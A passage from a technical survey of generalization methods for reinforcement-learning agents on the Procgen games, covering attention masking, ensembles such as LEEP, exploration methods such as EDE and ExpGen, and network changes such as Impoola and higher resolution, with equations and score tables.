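Horsch and colleagues build the removal into the policy network instead. A small convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of tokens, each describing one region and its position. Attention layers then let each token collect information from the others, with a weight for every pair of tokens. The new method switches individual pairs off. For tokens *i* and *j* in layer *l*, it draws a 0 or a 1:

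$$M^l_{ij}\sim\text{Bern}\left(\sigma\left((Q^l_m K^{l\top}_m)_{ij}+\beta\right)\right)$$

*Q* and *K* are learned summaries of the tokens, and the sigmoid function σ turns their match into a probability. The constant β sets how many pairs start out switched on. In the first layer, each decision depends only on the two tokens involved, so a strange background in one corner can't affect the mask between two tokens elsewhere. In later layers, the tokens contain information from other tokens, but only from those that the earlier masks let through.

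A further loss keeps most connections closed. Information can reach the output indirectly, for instance from one region to a second and from there to the output, so the program counts all the open paths through the layers and compares them with a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha-\tfrac{1}{\mu}|A^{\text{out}}|\right)^2\right]$$

|*A*^out| is the number of open paths, μ is the largest possible number and α is the fraction that should stay open, 0.05 by default. If 30% of the paths are open, the loss is (0.05 − 0.30)², or about 0.06. The rest of the training is ordinary PPO.

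They used the same easy-mode protocol on ten games, with ten runs per method and 100 test levels. Averaged over the ten games on OpenAI's scale, their per-game scores come out as follows:

| Policy network | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (standard PPO) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Attention | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Attention with input masking | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
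| Attention with masked connections | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Masked connections gave by far the best test score, and input masking gave no benefit on average, which supports the argument about unreliable masks. But masking connections improved the training score even more than the test score, so the gap between the two is wider than with plain attention. Much of the higher test score came from agents learning the games better, and only some from their skills carrying over better.

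The comparison includes no method from the rest of this section, but Moon and colleagues used the same protocol, so their results allow a rough check. On the same ten games, their DDCPG averaged 0.58 on new levels and their PPO averaged 0.31, close to the 0.29 here. The 2026 method therefore seems to perform about as well as DDCPG, which dates from 2022, although the code and the test levels differ.

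Masking helped more in games where an agent needs less of the screen. In Dodgeball, where mostly the player's surroundings matter, it raised the attention network's test score from 3.9 to 11.0, and every degree of masking that Horsch and colleagues tried helped. In Maze, where the agent has to take in nearly the whole layout to choose a direction, masking raised the score only from 4.9 to 5.4. An agent that can't see the screen gets 5. The same masked agents averaged 9.8 out of 10 on their training mazes.

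## Uncertainty about the level and the case for exploration, 2020–2023

Cropping images, separating the value network and masking attention all aim to stop a policy from relying on irrelevant features. These methods raised test scores in many Procgen games but did little in Maze and Heist. On new levels, Raileanu and Fergus's IDAAC scored 3.5 in Heist, the same as an agent with its image blanked out, and 5.6 in Maze, against 5 for the blind agent. From 2020 on, several groups argued that part of the generalization gap comes instead from uncertainty about the level. In their view, an agent trained on few levels is uncertain about what a new level is like, so it should behave differently from an agent that knows the level.

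### Training levels as fixed instances

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the fact that a training level never changes. In CoinRun the agent sees only the area around its character, so in a new level it can't know whether there is a saw behind the next crate, and a careful player would land and look before going on. In a training level, the agent has passed the same crate thousands of times and can take a running jump, because the other side has always been safe. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speed-running, in which people finish a game as fast as possible by memorizing it.

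Bertran and colleagues call a training level an instance and define it as a function that turns a sequence of actions into a sequence of states, observations and rewards. What lies behind a crate, for example, is random across the game as a whole but fixed within an instance. Earlier events in an episode therefore help predict later ones, because they show which instance the agent is in. Bertran and colleagues proved that a policy that identifies the level can score higher on the training levels than one that tracks only the true state of the game, but lower on the full game. Maximizing training reward can therefore favour a policy that does worse on the full game, however thoroughly the agent explores.

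An agent can also recognize a level by its layout, which recolouring the images doesn't hide. For example, only one training level may have two enemies before the first platform.

Their bound on the gap depends on how much the policy has absorbed about its particular training levels:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left|V^I_\pi-V_\pi\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|}\,\text{MI}(I,\pi)}$$

*V^I* is the policy's expected return on the training set *I*, *V* is its expected return on the full game, and |*I*| is the number of training levels. *C* is twice the largest possible return. MI is the mutual information, which measures how much information the finished policy contains about its training levels. In CoinRun the largest return is 10, so *C* is 20. With 500 training levels, the bound is about 1.3 points if MI is 1 nat (about 1.4 bits) and 4 points if MI is 10 nats. If MI is zero, the expected gap between *V^I*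 and *V* is also zero.

To reduce this information, Bertran and colleagues built an ensemble, a set of policies that act together. They split the training levels into groups. All groups share one image network with a memory module, but each has its own policy head and value head. The agent follows the average of all the policy heads, both while collecting experience and on new levels. If one of four heads gives a reckless jump a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.1, the average is 0.3, so the agent tries the jump a third as often as that one head would.

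They tested the method on the 2018 version of CoinRun, with 500 training levels and 256 million frames. A return of 8.23 means the agent solved about 82% of levels. The last column gives the average number of extra frames agents needed to reach the coin on training levels, compared with the baseline.

| Method | Training | Test | Extra frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (baseline) | 9.74 | 7.47 | – |
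| Baseline with L2 penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 1.3 |
| Baseline with L2 penalty and cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 3.3 |
| Policy ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 4.7 |

The ensemble closed about half the gap between the baseline's test score and that of an agent trained on unlimited levels. It beat the L2 penalty with cutout by only 0.24, and the reported spread on each score is about 0.2, so its advantage over ordinary regularization is uncertain. A version in which each head collected its own experience did worse on new levels, which suggests that acting on the average during training matters.

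The agent trained on unlimited levels had the lowest training score and was the slowest to reach the coin, as the speed-running argument predicts. But an episode lasts 45 to 50 frames and the standard deviation of the extra time is about 8, so the agent tended to be only modestly more cautious.

### Two doors and several tries

In CoinRun, part of the level lies off the screen, so the agent is uncertain about which level it is in. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the same uncertainty arises even when the screen shows everything. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that gives the exact location. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map correctly, so reinforcement learning teaches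 it to use the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better. Although the map shows where the otters are, a robot that can't read it reliably is in the same position as one that can't see the whole zoo.

A simplified game shows how uncertainty about the level affects the best policy. Each level has two doors with a coin behind one of them, and a map shows which. After opening the wrong door, the agent returns to the start and the screen looks the same as before. The agent always picks correctly on training levels, but it reads the map less reliably on a new level, so the door it favours has a 0.6 probability of being correct.

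An agent without memory that always picks its favourite door succeeds in 60% of new levels, however many tries it gets, because it repeats the same mistake in the other 40%. An agent that picks a door by coin toss fails only if it picks wrong every time, so it succeeds within *n* tries with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. An agent with memory can try its favourite door first and, if that fails, the other one.

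| Tries | Always the favourite door | Coin toss | Favourite, then the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| 8 | 60% | 99.6% | 100% |

With a single try, the fixed choice beats the coin toss, as in supervised learning, where a model should give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. With two or more tries, the fixed choice is the worst of the three. But on the training levels it always succeeds on the first try, so training gives the agent no reason to learn anything else.

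The best random policy isn't usually an even coin toss. Ghosh and colleagues worked it out for a guessing game in which each wrong guess costs one point, the agent can guess as often as it likes, and it has no memory. If *p*(*a*) is the probability that answer *a* is right, the agent should choose *a* with probability

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\sqrt{p(a)}$$

If the left door is correct with probability 0.9, the square roots of the two doors' probabilities are 0.95 and 0.32, so the agent should pick the left door 75% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1 for an even coin toss. In one level out of ten, an agent that always picks the left door would never find the correct one.

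They tested a version of this game with photographs of clothing. The agent has to say which of ten categories a picture belongs to. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and the picture stays the same until the agent guesses right or has used 20 guesses. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and gave it the result of every possible guess, so a lack of exploration in training couldn't explain its failures. On new pictures it often made a wrong guess and then repeated it. Two variants did just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

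### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues express the general argument with a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see the full state. Let *D* be everything the agent could have learned from its training levels. Many different games are consistent with *D*, and they differ in what happens on levels outside the training set. At the start of each episode, chance draws one of these games, and the agent has to play it without knowing which one it is. They call this the epistemic POMDP, because epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that more training levels would reduce. If the agent's prior beliefs about possible games are right, then the expected test return of a policy equals its expected return in the POMDP:

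$$J_{\text{POMDP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi)\mid D\right]$$

In a fully observed game, an agent can act optimally by always taking the same action in a given state. In a partially observed game (a POMDP), the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose actions at random. Standard reinforcement learning ignores this partial observability and finds a policy for the training levels alone. Ghosh and colleagues proved that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best one.

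Uncertainty about the level makes no difference if a single policy is optimal in every possible game. A policy that is optimal in nearly all of them can still do worse than random play, because its losses in the few exceptions may be very large.

Making a policy more random everywhere is not a general solution either. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a branching path whose exit is at either the far left or the far right. Suppose it has ten junctions, and a wrong exit sends the agent back to the start. An agent that picks a direction at random at the first junction and keeps turning that way finds the exit on half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn with probability 0.1 at each of the other nine junctions, it succeeds on 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%, of attempts. An agent that chooses at random at every junction succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. PPO's entropy bonus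 rewards randomness in every state, whether or not the agent is uncertain about it.

The argument may still help explain why random actions and a larger entropy bonus improved generalization in CoinRun, as Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2018. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that injected noise makes a game partially observed during training, so the agent gets some practice at acting under uncertainty, though not the kind it will face on new levels.

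### LEEP

Their algorithm, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), approximates the set of possible games with a small ensemble of policies:

1. The program draws four sets of levels at random from the 200 training levels, with repeats allowed, so the sets overlap.
2. It trains one policy on each set with PPO.
3. Each policy also pays a penalty for differing from a combined policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
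4. On new levels, the agent follows the combined policy.

The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i\pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

If all four policies turn left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, so does the combined policy. If the fourth instead turns right with probability 0.9, both maximums are 0.9 and the combined policy picks each direction half of the time. An average of the four would still turn left 70% of the time. The rule gives substantial probability to any action that at least one policy makes likely, and it did better than averaging in Ghosh and colleagues' tests.

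LEEP and PPO each trained for 50 million steps, with five runs each, in four games where earlier work had found large generalization gaps. LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but not LEEP. The penalty's weight was tuned on Maze, so the Maze result may be slightly inflated.

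Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, later tested LEEP on all 16 games with the usual 25 million steps. LEEP beat PPO on new mazes (6.6 to 5.6) and in Heist (4.5 to 2.4), but it scored far below PPO in several other games, including StarPilot (3.2 to 24.9) and Miner (1.1 to 7.8). Its training scores in those games were nearly as low, so the agents had failed to learn the games. LEEP divides its play among four policies, but this can't fully explain the failure, because doubling the number of steps left its Miner training score at 1.9. Ghosh and colleagues' theory may be sound, but LEEP is a crude approximation to it that worked in only a few games.

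### EDE: exploring during training

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent may also fail on new levels because it explored too little in training. Raileanu had co-written the DrAC and IDAAC papers, which attributed the generalization gap mainly to what the network learns to represent.

The first example is a grid of 5 × 5 squares. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same edge. At test time, it starts in a different corner. The agent stores a separate number for each action in each square, so it has no neural network and no features that could be irrelevant. Two agents are compared. One usually takes the action with the highest stored number and sometimes a random one. The other uses the upper-confidence rule that UCB-DrAC uses to choose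 transformations, which favors actions it has rarely tried. Both soon found the shortest route from the training corner. Over 100 runs, only the second reliably found the best route from the test corner, because it had learned about squares that it never needed in training.

Agents on new Procgen levels face a similar problem when a small mistake takes them off the route they know. They are more likely to recover if they visited such places in training. In BigFish, a path around the larger fish that is too slow on one level may be the best on another.

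Their method, EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble), estimates the return of each action with several value heads on a shared image network. Each head predicts a whole distribution of possible returns, as a list of quantiles (values that divide the distribution into equally likely parts). If θ_ij is quantile *j* from head *i*, with *M* heads and *N* quantiles, the uncertainty splits into two parts:

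$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\left(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\right)^2,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{ale}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\left(\bar\theta_j-Q\right)^2$$

θ̄_j is the average of quantile *j* over the heads, and *Q* is the average over all heads and quantiles. Suppose there are two heads with two quantiles each. If both heads predict returns of 4 and 8, the epistemic part is 0 and the other part, called aleatoric, is 4. The heads predict the same spread of returns, so more play would add no information. If one head predicts 2 and 6 and the other 6 and 10, the aleatoric part is still 4, but the epistemic part is now 4 as well, and more play could resolve the difference between their predictions.

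EDE picks the action with the highest *Q* + φσ_epi. The constant φ differs between the parallel copies of the game, so some copies explore more than others throughout training. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters on Procgen because the same screen can lead to different returns on different levels, like the opening scenes of the two Ninja levels in Raileanu and Fergus's example. More play doesn't remove that variation, so an agent that sought it out would waste its time. When Jiang and colleagues used the total uncertainty for the bonus, test scores fell significantly. They use "aleatoric" for uncertainty about which level the agent is in. This is compatible with Ghosh and colleagues' use of "epistemic", because the POMDP argument concerns uncertainty about what unseen levels are like, which more training levels would reduce.

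In easy mode with 25 million steps and five runs, EDE had almost three times the median normalized score of QR-DQN, the value-based method it extends. Its median was well above those of PPO and IDAAC, and its mean was close to IDAAC's. Jiang and colleagues tuned the settings on BigFish alone. On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, replacing a Rainbow agent's exploration method with EDE raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

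These scores average over games, so they don't show whether exploring during training solves Maze and Heist. They also don't separate better generalization from faster learning. Jiang and colleagues say exploration can help with both, and only the grid experiment isolates its effect on unfamiliar situations.

### ExpGen: exploring on the new level

Zisselman and colleagues focused on the games where invariance had failed. They used a version of Maze that hides the walls and the cheese and shows only the mouse's position. If overfitting came only from irrelevant detail on the screen, there should be little of it in this version. They trained an agent with memory on 128 such mazes. It solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it did no better than it had before training. The agent had learned to identify each training maze from how the mouse moved when it bumped into walls, and to follow a memorized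 route.

The experiment shows that an agent can memorize levels even when the screen reveals almost nothing about them. Invariance could still help in ordinary Maze, where the walls are visible and a network that computed the route from the image would solve any maze. Vlastelica and colleagues' network with a built-in path solver did roughly that. Zisselman and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need such knowledge of the game.

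Their main finding was that exploring generalizes better than seeking reward. They trained an agent with PPO without the game's own reward. At each step, it received

$$r_I(s_t)=\log\left\|s_t-s_t^{k\text{-NN}}\right\|_2$$

The second term inside the norm is the *k*-th most similar frame from earlier in the same episode (*k* = 2), and the program shrinks each frame to 21 × 21 pixels before comparing them. In Maze only the mouse moves, so two frames match only when the mouse is in the same place. The reward is therefore low in places the mouse has already visited twice, and the agent learns to cover the whole maze, which it needs memory to do well. Because the reward stops when the episode ends, the agent also learns to avoid the cheese.

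After training on 200 levels, the exploring agent lost 1.7% of its training score on new levels in Maze, 8.5% in Jumper and 4.3% in Miner. Agents trained on the game's reward lost 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. The exploring agent had the smaller relative drop in all 16 games except Ninja. The 1.7% may be too low, since a later table in the paper gives drops between 7.7% and 19.7% for Maze, depending on the value of *k*, but these are still far below 38.8%.

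Zisselman and colleagues argue that the reward in a training maze points to one route, which a network can memorize, while exploring calls for more varied behaviour that doesn't depend on where the cheese is. This fits Bertran and colleagues' bound, since such a policy contains no information about the rewards on its training levels. Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that why it should also cope with new walls is still an open question.

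An agent that only explores never eats the cheese. Their full method, ExpGen, combines the explorer with ten policies that PPO trains on the game's reward. On a new level, it works like this:

1. Each of the ten policies picks an action.
2. If enough of them agree (six in Maze, eight in Heist), the agent takes that action.
3. If they don't, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps, usually only a few.
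4. The agent consults the ten policies again in the new position.

In an unfamiliar part of a maze, the ten policies may choose different directions, so the explorer moves the mouse elsewhere. Near the cheese they are likely to agree, and the mouse eats it. The explorer acts for a random number of steps to prevent a loop in which it moves the mouse one square forward and the policies move it straight back.

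### Results in Maze and Heist

The table gives average returns in easy mode after training on 200 levels. Zisselman and colleagues ran ExpGen and LEEP themselves and took most of the other scores from earlier papers. In both games, a score of 8.3 means the agent solved 83% of levels.

| Method | Maze, training | Maze, test | Heist, training | Heist, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image blanked out | – | 5.0 | – | 3.5 |
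| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| UCB-DrAC | 8.5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| PPG | 9.0 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| IDAAC | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 9.6 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 |

ExpGen's lead is far larger than the variation between runs, which is about 0.2 in both games. The augmentation and separation methods score close to the blind agent, and in Heist they score near chance.

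An ablation on Maze shows that the improvement comes mainly from the explorer. The agent's test score was 8.2 when it used the explorer whenever its ten policies disagreed, and 6.2, slightly below LEEP's, when it took random actions instead. Random steps mostly move the mouse back and forth in a corridor, while the explorer heads for places it hasn't been. The size of the ensemble mattered little, as four policies scored 8.0. Giving an ordinary PPO agent memory didn't help, with a score of 5.4. The best policy on new levels generally uses memory, according to the POMDP argument, but training on reward gives an agent no reason to use its memory for anything except recognizing levels.

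ExpGen trains eleven networks. If each gets the full 25 million steps, as the setup suggests, the method uses about eleven times as many steps as PPO. But the extra steps are unlikely to explain its lead. With 50 million steps, PPO's training score in Heist rose from 6.1 to 8.0, while its test score rose only from 2.4 to 2.5. For each game, Zisselman and colleagues also chose how many policies must agree, and they mention no separate set of levels for making that choice.

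Maze also suits exploration because the cheese is worth 10 points no matter when the agent finds it, and a wrong turn only wastes time. Exploration is riskier in games where a wrong move kills the player. Zisselman and colleagues raise this problem and suggest using an ensemble of advantage estimates to rule out actions likely to end badly, but they did not test the idea.

### Learning from recorded play

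In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and never plays during training. Ghosh and colleagues note that their argument applies here too, since a limited set of recordings is also consistent with several possible games. Unlike EDE, the agent can't visit the places where it is most uncertain.

The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the recorded action for each image. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that a cloned agent scored 4.0 in Maze and 2.1 in Heist on held-out Procgen levels, averaged over three runs. An agent with its image blanked out scores 5 in Maze and 3.5 in Heist in easy mode, and 4 and 2 in hard mode. The cloned agent's scores were therefore about the same as or below the blind agent's in both games, whichever mode the experiment used. In CoinRun it scored 5.3, close to the blind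 agent's 5.

The method in *Imagined Autocurricula* lets an agent train beyond a fixed recording by learning a world model, a network that predicts how the game responds to actions. The agent practises in situations generated by the model, and a curriculum picks the most informative ones. According to the paper, this beat leading offline methods in all seven games tested. The result fits the case for exploration, although the agent can only practise situations that the model predicts reasonably well.

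### Exploration combined with invariance

Jiang and colleagues describe exploration as complementary to other ways of improving generalization and expect combining them to improve it further. ExpGen can be used to test this because its ten reward-seeking policies can be trained with IDAAC instead of PPO. The table shows averages of Zisselman and colleagues' per-game test scores, converted to OpenAI's normalized return.

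| Method | Maze and Heist | Other 14 games | All 16 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| LEEP | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| IDAAC | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Combining ExpGen with IDAAC gives the best overall score and keeps most of each method's strengths, but about four fifths of the lead over IDAAC alone comes from Maze and Heist. In the other 14 games, exploring on new levels adds almost nothing to IDAAC, and IDAAC alone is far ahead of ExpGen with PPO. In BigFish, for example, IDAAC scores 18.5 with or without ExpGen, while ExpGen with PPO scores 6.0. Irrelevant features therefore seem to account for a large part of the generalization gap in games like BigFish, while uncertainty about the route seems to account for most of it in Maze and Heist.

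Dodgeball fits neither account. In Zisselman and colleagues' comparison, the best test score on the game is 4.2 out of a possible 19, achieved by UCB-DrAC. They suggest that Dodgeball may be a different kind of problem that needs a different approach.

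## Network design and image resolution, 2024–2026

Most earlier methods, from RAD to ExpGen, kept the IMPALA network at its original width, although the OpenAI team had found in 2020 that wider versions did better on new levels. From 2024 on, several groups left the learning algorithm alone and changed the network or the images. Some of their agents score higher on new levels than PPG or IDAAC, so it is unclear how much of the earlier gains required a special method.

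### Several frames at once

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, started from VSOP, an algorithm Jesson had co-written. VSOP sets negative advantages to zero, so its policy learns only from actions that turned out better than expected. It explores using dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network. Each random choice of units gives a slightly different policy, and the agent acts on one such policy at a time. These policies should differ most in states where the network is uncertain, so the agent should explore most there.

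Jesson and Jiang gave the agent the last 8 frames instead of one. A single frame of Miner shows where a boulder is, but not whether it is falling. They also replaced the network's 2D convolutions with 3D ones. A 2D filter slides across the image's width and height and combines all the stacked frames at once. A 3D filter covers a few frames at a time and also slides along the time axis, so the same filter can detect a falling boulder early or late in the sequence. A larger version, VSOP-3D+, uses 16 frames and twice as many channels per layer.

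They trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, with five runs per game, and report the optimality gap:

$$\text{optimality gap}=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\min(x,1)\right]$$

The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs' normalized returns on new levels fall short of 1. Returns above 1 count as 1, so a high-scoring run can't make up for one that falls short. If two runs score 0.5 and 1.2, the gap is 1 − (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25. Unlike the generalization gap, it doesn't use the training score.

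The optimality gap fell from 0.58 for VSOP to 0.36 for VSOP-3D+, while the mean score rose from 0.42 to 0.64. For each method, the gap and the mean add up to 1, so the runs practically never scored above 1. The reported 38% cut in the gap and 52% rise in the mean are therefore the same improvement of 0.22.

VSOP-3D, with 8 frames and the original width, already clearly beat VSOP. VSOP-3D+ changed the number of frames, the width, the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data all at once, so it is unclear which changes helped. Together, they did not improve scores in Jumper or CaveFlyer and lowered the score in Plunder. At the speed of a human player, 16 frames cover about one second. That is enough to show how fast things move, but not which parts of a large world the agent has already searched, which may be why Jumper didn't improve.

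The same changes did not help PPO, and in some games they made it worse. This agrees with the OpenAI team's finding that stacking four frames made little difference to PPO in most games. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO explores too little to collect data that a better network could make use of, and that a larger network then memorizes repetitive data more easily. They did not test this explanation, and other network changes have since improved PPO a great deal.

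### Averaging instead of flattening

The IMPALA network's convolutions turn the image into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where each kind of pattern appears in the image. The network then flattens the maps into a single list of numbers, which a fully connected layer reduces to 256 numbers for the policy and value heads.

Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, began to doubt this step after a programming mistake. They were testing a method that removes weights during training, and the mistake removed nearly all the weights of that fully connected layer and no others, yet the agent still played well.

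Their network, Impoola, averages each feature map into a single number before the fully connected layer:

$$g^c=\frac{1}{H\,W}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}F^c_{ij}$$

*F^c* is feature map *c*, with height *H* and width *W*. With a 64 × 64 image and twice the original width, the convolutions produce 64 maps of 8 × 8. Flattening these gives 4,096 numbers, and connecting them to 256 outputs takes 1,048,832 parameters. Averaging each map instead gives 64 numbers, so the layer needs 16,640 parameters. The whole network shrinks from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488, but it isn't noticeably faster because the unchanged convolutions do nearly all the arithmetic.

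A game-playing agent needs to know where objects are, and averaging loses only their absolute positions. The network can detect before the averaging that a larger fish is just to the player's left, because by the last layer each number in a map depends on a region 141 pixels wide, more than the whole image. Trumpp and colleagues tested this in BigFish by moving all the fish together by up to 8 pixels against a fixed background. The IMPALA agent's action probabilities changed a lot, and the Impoola agent's changed much less.

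The Impoola experiments used PPO with five runs per game and compared agents by the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. On the easy protocol, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network tested, with 35% fewer parameters. At double width, the two networks scored similarly on the training levels, so most of Impoola's advantage there came from better generalization. In hard mode, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, Impoola did better on both training and test levels.

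They also tried DQN, with 200 easy levels. It scored well below PPO, but Impoola improved its scores on both sets of levels too.

IMPALA kept an early lead in CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player. The player always stays at the same place on the screen, so a network that encodes absolute positions has an advantage. The lead disappeared over the longer training in hard mode. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied average pooling in parallel and found that it lets image-based agents benefit from deeper as well as wider networks.

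### Sharper images

Procgen's images have been 64 × 64 pixels since the first release, so each square of a 25 × 25 maze is less than three pixels wide. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Procgen-HD, which draws the same games at any resolution without showing more of the level.

Flattening makes higher resolution expensive in parameters. The convolutions shrink the image by a factor of 8 in each direction, so the number of values to flatten grows with the square of the resolution. For a network of triple width, the fully connected layer has the following sizes:

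| Image | Feature map | Parameters after flattening | Parameters after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 × 8 | 1,573,120 | 24,832 |
| 96 × 96 | 12 × 12 | 3,539,200 | 24,832 |
| 112 × 112 | 14 × 14 | 4,817,152 | 24,832 |

The rest of the network has 877,520 parameters at every resolution. Training still takes about 2.7 times as long at 112 × 112 as at 64 × 64 with either network, because the convolutions have more pixels to process and averaging doesn't reduce that work.

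Trumpp and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, with five runs per game, at five resolutions and three widths. IMPALA's best test score was 0.527, at quadruple width and 80 × 80 pixels, with most of the improvement coming from width. Its scores fell at higher resolutions. Impoola improved with every increase in resolution and reached 0.674 at quadruple width and 112 × 112. That was 28% above IMPALA's best and about 18% above Impoola's own score at double width and 64 × 64. Both best scores are slightly inflated because they were chosen from 15 combinations by test score. Impoola's best came from the largest combination tested, so a larger one might score higher.

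Nearly all of these agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels, so they differ in how well they generalize. Even the best Impoola agents had a gap of about 0.23 between training and test scores. That is no smaller than the default PPO agent's gap in Raileanu and colleagues' experiments, although the Impoola agents scored far higher on both sets of levels.

With unlimited training levels, higher resolution helped less. Both networks did better at 96 × 96 than at 64 × 64 in hard mode after 100 million steps. The paper gives the number of hard training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

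The largest improvements came in games with small or distant objects, including Dodgeball, StarPilot, Maze and Heist. In StarPilot on hard levels, scores kept rising as resolution increased up to 224 × 224. Zisselman and colleagues had suggested that Dodgeball may be a different kind of problem, and part of the reason may be that the agent couldn't detect the balls reliably. In Maze and Heist, some of what looked like uncertainty about the route may also have been poor perception. The improvement doesn't rule out the exploration account, since a network can detect every wall and still fail to work out the route.

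To find out why flattening does badly, Trumpp and colleagues made other changes to the IMPALA network. Larger filters, which let each output depend on more of the image, didn't help. Reducing the fully connected layer's output from 256 numbers to 50 lowered the training score and raised the test score. Adding a fourth block of convolutions, which shrinks the maps further before flattening, worked better still. These results suggest that a large fully connected layer makes it easy to memorize levels, and that averaging works at least partly by removing most of that layer.

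### Value-based agents

Value-based methods such as Rainbow and DQN have mostly trailed PPO on Procgen, with EDE the main exception. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the training target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

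Suppose that moving right earns a reward of 1. The update raises the estimated value of moving right in that state, and also in the next state, because the two images look alike and the network uses the same output for the same action. Moving right then looks best in the next state too, so it enters the target and pushes the first estimate up again. If the agent replays this one step over and over, the estimate approaches

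$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a single reward of 1 can grow into an estimated return of 100 if the target keeps reusing the value of the action that earned it. Chen and colleagues prevent this by excluding that action from the target after a positive reward. They also average a group of networks, use one network to choose the target's action and another to estimate its value, and reset any layer in which a few weights have grown much larger than the rest.

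The agent trained on the first 200 easy levels for 25 million steps and was tested on levels with higher seeds. Its interquartile mean (IQM) was 0.39, against 0.27 for PPO, and its mean was 0.40, against 0.33. The PPO scores come from OpenAI's published results rather than a new run, and there is no comparison with EDE. The evidence for the forbidden action is also weak, because it clearly helped in only one of the four Atari games in an ablation.

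The agent did well in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot but made little progress in Chaser, Heist and Maze. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards and the need for exploration, which their method doesn't address. On Atari, the oversized weights appeared mainly in the fully connected layers after the convolutions, especially the layer that receives the flattened maps. Averaging the maps would shrink that layer, but they didn't try it.

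### Whether the gains add up

Some recent results can't be compared with these. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses eight games in hard mode, with 500 levels and 50 million steps. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) mixes easy and hard levels and scores its agents on the 200 levels they trained on, so it doesn't measure generalization.

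All agents in the next table trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. The scores are their normalized returns on new levels. The PPG and DDCPG scores come from Moon and colleagues' runs, and the IDAAC score is calculated from Raileanu and Fergus's per-game results.

| Agent | Change to the network or image | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| VSOP | None | 0.42 | 0.43 |
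| PPG | None | 0.49 | – |
| IDAAC | None | 0.50 | – |
| DDCPG | None | 0.56 | – |
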